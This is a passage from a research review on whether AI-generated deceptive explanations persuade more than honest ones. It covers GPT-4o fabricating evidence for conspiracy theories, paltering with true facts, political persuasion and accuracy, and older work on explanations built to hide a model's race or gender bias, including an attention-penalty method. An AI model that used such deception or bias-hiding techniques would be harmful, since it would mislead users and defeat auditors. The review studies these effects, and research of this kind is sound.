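Very large changes were more common in the honest direction. In the first experiment, belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, and rose by that much for 8% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, though they say this needs more research.

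Part of the difference could again come from the limits of the scale. People started at 55 on average, so probably more of them started too high to rise by 40 points (at 65, for example) than too low to fall by 40 (at 35, for example).

People liked the deceptive AI better than the honest one. On average, they rated its arguments higher for quality (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative. They also said it gave them more information that was new to them (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale). General trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the deceptive kind (0.51 against 0.37 on a seven-point scale). The pattern was the same in the second experiment.

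Danry and colleagues suggested that deceptive explanations did better in the headline experiment because they were more novel. The novelty ratings from the conspiracy conversations count against this, since people rated the deceptive AI as more novel and it still didn't change belief significantly more than the honest AI. But people had picked theories they half believed, so the deceptive AI was supporting a belief they already leaned towards, while the honest AI was arguing against it. That may also be why the honest AI seemed less collaborative.

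The results varied by topic. For theories about 9/11, which 43 people chose, the honest case lowered belief by 26 points and the deceptive case raised it by 19. For election manipulation, which 56 people chose, the deceptive case raised belief by 14 points and the honest case lowered it by 6, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Most of the groups, including these two, were too small to show for which theories the deceptive case is more persuasive than the honest one.

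### When the AI had to tell the truth

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. They used another AI model with live web access to score the accuracy of the factual claims from all three experiments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief gain when arguing for the theory | Belief loss when arguing against it | Average accuracy of claims (for, against) |
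|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70, 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77, 89 |
| Standard, truthful claims only | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90, 91 |

The rule removed more than half of the deceptive side's effect and hardly changed the honest side's.

One reason is that GPT-4o didn't always do as instructed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so. Often it opened in favour of the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations *lowered* belief by 14.4 points on average. For the overall average to be 4.8, the other 85% must have raised belief by about 8.1 points:

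(4.83 + 0.146 × 14.4) / 0.854 ≈ 8.1

A little under half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't make the case, and the rest came from conversations in which it made a weaker case.

The January version of the paper appears to overstate how much weaker the case became. It gives a "67% relative efficacy reduction" compared with standard GPT-4o, and 58% compared with the jailbroken one. But 8.1 is about 68% of 11.9 and about 59% of 13.7, so the published percentages are almost certainly the share of the effect that remained. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, the true reduction compared with the standard version was about a third.

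Even so, honest conversations had a larger effect than deceptive ones. The difference was 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 6.11) when Costello and colleagues compared the conversations in which GPT-4o did promote a theory with honest conversations about theories it would have agreed to promote. That is only just significant, and the revised paper labels everything from this experiment exploratory because the researchers hadn't preregistered it separately.

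Another weakness of the comparison with earlier experiments is that different people took part. The new participants' average age was 48, compared with 59 in the first two experiments. But the honest side did about as well as before, so the new participants probably weren't just harder to persuade in general.

This is some of the best evidence that liars benefit from being free to make things up. Even with an AI arguing for it, the false side lost about a third of its effect when it couldn't use made-up evidence, while the true side lost very little. But with made-up evidence, the false side was only as persuasive as the true side. If this result is right, made-up evidence compensates for a shortage of real evidence but doesn't give lies an overall advantage.

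### Misleading people with true claims

GPT-4o could still raise belief in false theories under the truth rule. Costello and colleagues describe its method as *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. An AI arguing that planes spray mind-control chemicals could truthfully say that the CIA once gave LSD to unwitting citizens and that scientists have studied releasing particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Neither fact supports the theory, but someone who reads them together may think they do.

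Paltering still counts as deceptive explanation because the conclusion is false. It is also harder to catch, since a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find nothing wrong.

The quarter of deceptive conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. In the first, that is almost exactly the average for all deceptive conversations, so greater accuracy does not seem to have made the AI less persuasive.

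However, the researchers didn't assign accuracy at random within an experiment, and accuracy probably depends on the theory. An AI can use mostly real facts to argue that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but it has to invent more to argue that the moon landings were faked. The most accurate conversations may have been persuasive because they were about theories with more real evidence behind them.

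### The corrective conversation

After the deceptive conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. Participants then had a second conversation, with a fresh copy of GPT-4o instructed to identify and correct each false claim. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had been at the start. In the second experiment, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, to 3.2 below the start. (The published rises and falls don't add up exactly. They imply final levels 4.0 and 2.7 points below the start.)

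Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the deception, which is true compared with people's starting beliefs. Compared with hearing only the honest case, the correction undid most of the damage but not all. People who heard only the honest case ended 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 12.9 points below in the second. People who heard the lie and then the correction believed the theory more than that group at the end, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

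The correction also had unusual advantages. It came minutes after the deception, and the correcting AI could read the whole earlier conversation and the deceptive AI's instructions, which a fact-checker wouldn't normally have. Participants had also just learned that they had been lied to, so some may have lowered their ratings because that seemed sensible, even if the corrections didn't persuade them.

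### Political persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants across three experiments, but *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, refers to surveys instead of people, so some people may have taken part more than once.

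Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so these estimates isolate the effect of persuasion better than the ones for conspiracy theories. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 3 points more. The effects had partly faded a month later.

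The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

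Another AI model then checked 466,769 of these claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but a smaller share when the models were most persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

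| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025, against the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models with a second model picking their most persuasive replies, against the same models without it | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models trained on successful conversations, against the same models without that training | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
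| The most persuasive combination of methods, against the average | +6.5 points | −14 points |

Most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The open models trained on successful conversations were an exception, since they became more accurate without becoming noticeably less persuasive.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 people in the United States talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. Similar experiments with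 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about 10 points.

In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, despite explicit instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, see this as a sign that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information the models have learned. If so, these false claims are more like an ordinary chatbot's mistakes than like the deceptive explanations in the quiz and headline experiments.

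### Whether the false claims do the persuading

In both political studies, persuasion and inaccuracy tended to rise together, but something else could be causing both. As an expert noted in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, neither study claims that the models persuaded people because they made more false statements.

The obvious candidate is the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that their most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these gives a rough count of each kind:

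| | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 4.7 | 0.9 | 9.4 points |
| Most persuasive combination | 15.8 | 6.8 | 15.9 points |

The most persuasive models made about six more false claims and eleven more true ones per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points, even if true and false claims were equally persuasive. The models may have made more false claims because a model that has to keep producing facts starts to run out of accurate ones.

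In one of two checks of their own, Hackenburg and colleagues looked across all their conditions for a link between persuasion and the number of inaccurate claims, holding the total number of claims constant. They found no evidence that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion. One would expect this result if replacing a true claim with a false one made no difference. But the conditions also differed in their models and strategies, so this check doesn't isolate the effect of falsehood.

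The other check was an experiment that compared Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, when told to use fabricated information with the same model under the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive when told to fabricate, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.157). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.5 points, so any benefit from telling the model to fabricate was probably no more than about 0.3 points.

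This is good evidence that ordering that model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, but it shows little about the effect of false claims, because the order raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At 20 claims per conversation, that is one extra false claim every two conversations. Even if each false claim added 0.6 points to the persuasive effect and each true one added 0.3, the expected difference would be 0.15 points, far too small for this experiment to detect.

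The election experiment results don't suggest that false claims are much more persuasive either. The pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris one and persuaded opposing voters less. However, the chatbots argued for different candidates to different voters, and Harris voters may have been harder to persuade for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* has the subheading "AIs are equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". This goes further than the political data, which give no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones. Only a strong test could show that they persuade equally well.

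### Why more claims might persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across the human and AI conditions. Unconstrained AI made about 37 of these claims per conversation, while a constrained version made about 12. The researchers say they can't tell from their data why the number of claims is linked to persuasion. Each claim may add a little, more claims may improve the odds of including the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case.

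If people are persuaded by the number of claims, an invented claim works as well as a real one, provided nobody notices. Inventing claims would then help most on subjects with few real facts to offer. If people instead need to hear one particular argument, a liar could invent it, which would be a real advantage over someone limited to the truth.

More facts may not always make an AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers seven models and 19,145 people. One experiment compared a simple instruction to persuade with an instruction to persuade through information, on topics such as immigration and a $15 minimum wage. The second instruction worked better for some models but not others. The link between information and persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on which models they tested.

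### What a direct test requires

The best test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that may lie or one that may not, with both arguing for the same position on the same issue. The chatbots should make similar numbers of claims, because otherwise any difference in persuasion could come from the number of claims rather than the lying. The Llama comparison had this basic structure but included too few lies. The truth rule for conspiracy theories changed the AI's claims much more, raising their average accuracy from 77 to 90 when it argued the false side, but the researchers tested the rule on a separate group of people.

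The opinion experiment by Yeo and colleagues also came close. Manipulated information changed opposing opinions more than factual arguments did, which seems to conflict with the Llama result. The most likely reason is that Yeo and colleagues altered more, building the whole argument around manipulated information. Their participants also read a fixed text and couldn't question it.

A trial of this kind also needs to check how often the AI lies when it is allowed to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the instructions allowed the AI to lie if that would make its side more persuasive, but did not require it to. If a model with such permission tells the truth nine times out of ten, comparing it with a truthful model mostly compares true statements with other true statements. A small difference in persuasion would show that permission to lie matters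 little for that model, but not how persuasive each lie is.

### How contested beliefs differ from quiz questions

Researchers can't label one side of a debate over raising the minimum wage to $15 as honest, as they can with answers to a quiz. A chatbot can argue for the increase with false job figures or against it with accurate ones. Political experiments can therefore compare false evidence with true evidence, but not deceptive explanations with honest ones.

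Most conspiracy theories are known to be true or false, but experts still disagree about some, such as the laboratory origin of Covid-19. An AI that argues against one of these disputed theories can't clearly be classed as honest. Removing them would make the comparison between true and false conclusions cleaner, but would leave out some of the theories that people find most plausible.

People also know more about political questions than about most trivia. Someone who has followed Donald Trump for ten years has already heard most of what a chatbot could say about him. This may be why the American election conversations had small effects, while Lin and colleagues found their largest shift on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, as Scientific American reports. Few voters would have heard the arguments about that measure as often.

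In the British experiments, the average conversation with the AI moved people who initially disagreed with it by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. People who already agree may have less room to move, or may hear less that is new to them. An experiment that uses most of its false claims to argue for positions people oppose would therefore make false claims look more persuasive than they are.

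Choosing a scale is harder for opinions than for facts. A rating of 80 for support of a higher minimum wage isn't a probability, so the Bayesian benchmark doesn't apply and there is no good reason to convert the ratings to log-odds. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing people who start with the same rating and hear arguments for the same side, varying only whether the evidence is true.

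The harm is also harder to see. A quiz-taker who believes a lie gets the question wrong, but a voter who changes their mind about the minimum wage hasn't necessarily made a mistake, even if some of the chatbot's figures were false. To measure the harm, researchers could ask people afterwards about the specific facts in dispute, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminated in places that tried it. False claims might have the same effect on opinions as true ones but leave people with a much less accurate picture of the facts.

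## Studies of misleading machine explanations before language models

Researchers were testing misleading machine explanations before chatbots could write them. These experiments date from about 2018 to 2023, and most showed people highlighted words, simple rules or coloured maps over images instead of arguments in prose. Several also tested whether an explanation can mislead people about the AI itself, which the newer experiments do not test.

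### Explaining a model and justifying an answer

In these older studies, an explanation was an account of how a machine had reached a decision. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) might label a beer review positive. A second program would estimate which words had most influenced that label, and the reader would see them highlighted in the review. LIME, a widely used method, makes this estimate by fitting a simple formula that approximates the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. The equivalent for images is a saliency map, a heatmap showing which parts of the picture mattered most. Other methods summarise a whole classifier as a short list of if-then rules.

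In the MIT experiment, Danry and colleagues supplied the verdict, so GPT-3's reasons did not describe an earlier decision by the model. A text like that justifies an answer and can mislead people only about the world. A highlighted review, by contrast, explains a model's decision. The classifier may misclassify the review, and the highlights may also misrepresent how it reached its decision.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, set out the combinations open to someone who controls what users see:

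| | Reasons match the model | Reasons don't match the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real decision | The truth | A real decision with false reasons |
| An altered decision | A false decision with reasons that support it | A false decision with false reasons |

The deceptive headline explanations in the MIT experiment come closest to a false decision with supporting reasons. The experiment did not include real decisions with false reasons. For example, an insurer's model might accurately predict customers' costs from health records that the law forbids it to use, and the insurer might leave health out of the explanation. Customers would then be deceived about the basis of a correct prediction. People may not react much to this kind of falsehood. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, cites earlier evidence that most people who see a flawed explanation of a correct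 decision try to reconcile the two before they doubt the decision.

"Truth" in this scheme means truth about the model. If a classifier labels a sarcastic review as positive, and the highlights correctly show that the word "wonderful" caused the error, the explanation is faithful even though its conclusion is false. But the explanation is mistaken for a reader who wants to know about the review.

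Schneider and colleagues also proved that some deception is undetectable without outside knowledge. If a system calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, with reasons to match, someone who knows nothing about cats and dogs can't catch it. Hiding a factor is riskier because comparing cases can expose it. If two job applications differ only in the applicant's gender and the model treats them differently, gender must have mattered, even if the explanation doesn't mention it. An auditor who can run many cases can therefore catch a lie about a model this way, but someone reading one explanation of one headline can't.

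### Hiding a model's bias

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested misleading explanations using American bail decisions. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often chose earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two facts the students most often chose, and predicted with 83% accuracy whether a defendant would flee or reoffend.

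Next they produced three sets of rules that imitated the model, each matching at least 97% of its predictions. A set of rules can do this without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. In the simplest case, two facts always go together, so a rule that uses one makes exactly the same predictions as a rule that uses the other. The rules can therefore match almost all of the model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them.

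Each of 41 students saw one set of rules, chosen at random, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First imitation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second imitation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third imitation | Left out | Included | 88% |

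The groups had only about ten students each, and only one student in each of the top two groups trusted the model. Even so, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had also told the students that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani stress that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the most misleading rules as after seeing the real ones. But the real rules were a reason to distrust the model, and about 91% of the students who saw them did distrust it. Of those who saw the most misleading rules, 88% trusted it. The two sets of rules were therefore about equally persuasive, and the misleading ones were not 9.8 times as persuasive as the real ones.

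The experiment also had no group that judged the model without seeing any rules, so it can't show how much either explanation changed people's judgments. And the misleading rules had an unusual advantage, because the same students had told the researchers beforehand what would make a model acceptable.

Six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that asking questions protects people from being misled if the answers are honest. In the quiz experiment, Claude could answer such questions with invented evidence.

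Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, hid bias in a different kind of explanation. *Attention weights* are numbers that a neural network gives to the words of a text when it combines them into a prediction. They add up to 1, and researchers often read them as showing which words mattered. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty for attention to forbidden words:

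penalty = −λ log(1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the share of attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as *A* approaches 1. The network therefore learns to keep *A* low while still predicting well.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data arranged so that gender was a useful clue. In one network, the penalty cut the share of attention on gender words from 50% to less than 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The same kind of network reached only 93.3% without the gender words, so the network trained with the penalty must still have been using them. It could pass the information to neighbouring words before the attention step.

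Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions from each version, with words highlighted according to attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original network's predictions and none of the altered network's. They also scored how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the original an average of 3.00 out of 4 and the altered version 2.67. With three raters, the scores total nine and eight, a difference of one point.

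The students also saw a network that an earlier method had altered to put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word. They found no sign of gender bias there either. They had believed the misleading highlights that looked sensible, but they gave these the lowest possible score, 1.00.

Schneider and colleagues also altered word highlights, removing some and adding random noise to others. They concluded from an experiment with 200 people that such changes can fool users. A program trained on labelled examples could detect the changes with more than 80% accuracy.

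### Explanations with little or no content

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a machine version of the copier experiment in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty Germans with IT backgrounds used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

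| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues describe these results without testing them statistically, because the groups are so small. With ten people in each group, four salads in one and none in the other would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

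One of the "empty" explanations also had some content. People were told that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", because the algorithm had calculated it. That is a poor reason, but the promise of the best result may have persuaded people more than the word "since" did. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The experiment included no false explanations, so it can't show whether they persuade more than true ones.

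Other researchers found that poor explanations can reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human viewer. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022), participants rated the truthfulness of heatmaps over blurred photographs. They gave faithful heatmaps an average of 7.83 out of 10 and distorted ones between 3.05 and 4.98.

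These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the diet app. Viewers can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a photograph, but users have no reason to dispute a statement that an algorithm needs their details.

### Right and wrong advice from the same machine

Other researchers gave people advice from a classifier, some of it wrong, and measured how often people followed it. Nobody intended the errors to mislead, so most of the wrong explanations in this section are mistakes rather than deliberate deceptions.

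Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with 80 people in each version of the task. Unaided, people were right about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Highlighted words without a classifier's verdict helped only slightly. The verdict alone raised accuracy to about 62%, and adding a statement that the classifier was 87% accurate raised it to about 75%. Showing highlights with the verdict worked about as well as adding that statement.

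People could have reached 87% accuracy by following the classifier every time, so this result is weaker evidence that explanations help than it seems. When a machine is much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will also improve their accuracy.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and on 13 of the 20 LSAT questions. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding an explanation, as the label-only group does in the MIT experiment.

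Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy with confidence scores alone and 88% when highlighted words were added. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses these data and also finds no significant improvement from explanations.

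The LSAT questions come closest in this literature to the MIT experiment. Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that could write reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations. For correct answers, the researcher shortened the explanation in a test-preparation book. For wrong answers, the researcher made up a supporting argument in the same tone and of similar length. On seven of the 20 questions, participants therefore read a deliberately deceptive explanation, though one written by a human.

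The wrong explanations probably had more influence than the right ones, measured in percentage points of accuracy. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the gains on right advice and the losses on wrong advice must have roughly cancelled out. With the AI right on 42 reviews and wrong on eight, it takes a loss of 5.25 points (42/8) on the second group to cancel a one-point gain on the first. For the LSAT questions, the ratio is 13/7, or about 1.9. Small errors in the averages make the exact ratios unreliable.

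But as in the quizzes, explanations had less room to raise accuracy where the AI was right than to lower it where the AI was wrong. People who saw only confidence scores averaged 89% on the beer reviews. Even if they corrected all eight of the AI's errors, they must have been right on at least 87% of the reviews it judged correctly, so explanations could add at most 13 points there. By the same arithmetic, they were right on at least 31% of the reviews the AI got wrong, so their accuracy there had at least 31 points to fall.

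The book reviews were an exception, because highlighted words improved accuracy by 5% compared with confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, and that being told after every answer whether they were right may have led people to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both verdicts when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Similarly, reading arguments for both answers didn't help judges in the early debate experiments.

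Later studies also mostly find that explanations don't improve decisions on average. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found they had no significant effect on people's performance. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the explanation was a forecast of what would happen. People who saw it overrode 29.1% of wrong recommendations, compared with an average of 35.1% across all three conditions. They followed 83.8% of right ones, compared with an average of 81.6%. The forecasts seem to have increased reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice, but the results are preliminary.

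The form of the explanation may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations listing important features disrupted people's sound intuitions, while explanations using similar examples led to correct decisions more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) instead links explanations containing examples to more reliance on wrong advice.

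### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. On this account, people accept wrong advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

One study used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line or as a written list of moves ("left, left, up, right..."). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so every false explanation contained a visible error.

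In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In hard mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced these mistakes. The written route contained the same information but didn't help at any difficulty, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

A small follow-up made the errors more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but each faced only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could still be a few per cent. In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents made people accept fewer wrong exits.

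Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that people who saw routes written as a hard-to-read list of moves accepted more wrong exits than people who saw no reasons. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews this literature, notes contrasting evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust, whatever its quality. Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately kept the effects of trust small, for example by always calling the AI's answers "suggestions", so other settings could give a different result.

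Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because everything needed to refute a false route is on the screen. Readers can't learn from the bus-tour text that the Abort-a-Palooza never happened. They would have to look elsewhere, which may take longer than most people think is worthwhile for a headline.

### Did wrong explanations persuade more than right ones?

| Study | Honest comparison | Result |
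|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Yes, the model's real rules | The real rules and the most misleading ones each convinced about nine in ten |
| Eiband and colleagues | No false explanations to compare | Empty and real reasons earned similar trust |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Yes, unaltered attention | Altered highlights seemed almost as credible as the originals |
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes, explanations of right advice | On two of three tasks, explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more |
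| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Partly, since the main analysis covers only wrong advice | Explanations reduced mistakes when they were easy to check, and otherwise made no clear difference |

None of these studies gives good evidence that wrong explanations are inherently more persuasive. Overall, people followed right and wrong explanations to a similar extent unless they could see the error. Where wrong explanations appeared to influence people more, as with the beer reviews, people had started close to the right answer.

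Newer evidence from explanations in ordinary language broadly fits this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they correctly overrode did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). The effects on right and wrong advice did not differ significantly (p = 0.387), so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If anything, explanations increased acceptance slightly more when the advice was right. This supports the finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations don't help people spot errors, but it doesn't clearly confirm that they make wrong advice more persuasive.

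The headline experiment's results match Lai and Tan's finding that the verdict matters more than the reasons. But if the small extra effect of the experiment's deceptive reasons is real, free text may mislead people in a way that a list of maze moves doesn't.

A language model can now write the arguments for wrong LSAT answers that a researcher had to write by hand in 2020. In their experiments on hidden bias, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested misleading accounts of how a model decides. The headline, quiz and conspiracy experiments all tested justifications of answers instead, so they neither confirm nor overturn what the pair found.

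## Wrong advice with reasons in fact-checking, medicine and other skilled work

Most bad advice from an AI is accidental. A chatbot sometimes gets a diagnosis wrong, and it explains the wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. Several studies give people a mix of right and wrong advice, and some of these studies test doctors, who weren't included in the deception experiments.

In some of these experiments, the wrong advice is a model's own mistake. In others, researchers plant the error by asking a model to defend a wrong answer, altering its output or simulating an AI that errs.

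When a study uses a model's real mistakes, the right and wrong advice fall on different questions, and the ones the model gets wrong may be harder for people too. To correct for this, researchers need to measure people's accuracy without AI help on each set of questions. Planted errors can go on any question, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may be more or less convincing than a model's real mistakes. When a model is asked to write an explanation for a wrong answer, that explanation counts as deceptive rather than mistaken.

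### Checking claims with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used mistakes a language model had really made. Their 80 participants judged claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. For each claim, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, read the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a short paragraph explaining whether the claim was true. It judged 78% of the claims correctly.

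Each of five groups had 16 people, who judged 20 claims each. The table gives their accuracy.

| What people saw | Claims the AI got right | Claims the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| The paragraphs and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Right explanations raised accuracy by 26 points and mistaken ones lowered it by 14, even though there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. Right explanations corrected two-thirds of the answers that would have been wrong, while mistaken ones spoiled under a third of those that would have been right. Because the groups were so small, the 12-point gap between the two effects has a standard error of about 9. This is weak evidence that right explanations persuade more, and it doesn't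 suggest the reverse.

GPT-3.5's mistakes may have been unusually easy to catch. When people recognized that an explanation was wrong, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, but its explanation gave the same places of death and burial. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their mistakes rarer but harder to notice, though Si and colleagues didn't test this.

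They also had no group that saw the AI's verdict without reasons, so the 14-point loss could have come from the reasons or from the verdict alone. In the MIT headline experiment, the verdict alone accounted for most of the effect.

The group that read arguments for both answers offers a better comparison of deceptive and honest explanations. For each claim, GPT-3.5 wrote one paragraph arguing that it was true and another arguing that it was false, so one of the two was normally deceptive. If both had been equally convincing, people should have stayed near their unaided accuracy of 59%. Their accuracy, weighted by how often the AI was right, was about 69%.

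The true argument seems to have had an advantage when people saw both side by side, unlike in the early debate experiments. But part of this advantage arose because the model sometimes failed to argue for the false answer. In 27% of the written reasons that Si and colleagues analysed, people said both paragraphs pointed to the same answer. Sometimes the model refused to argue the false side, and sometimes it claimed to argue that side but conceded the point.

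Showing both arguments raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the explanation was right. On these figures, showing both gives higher overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time (14/35).

### Political headlines

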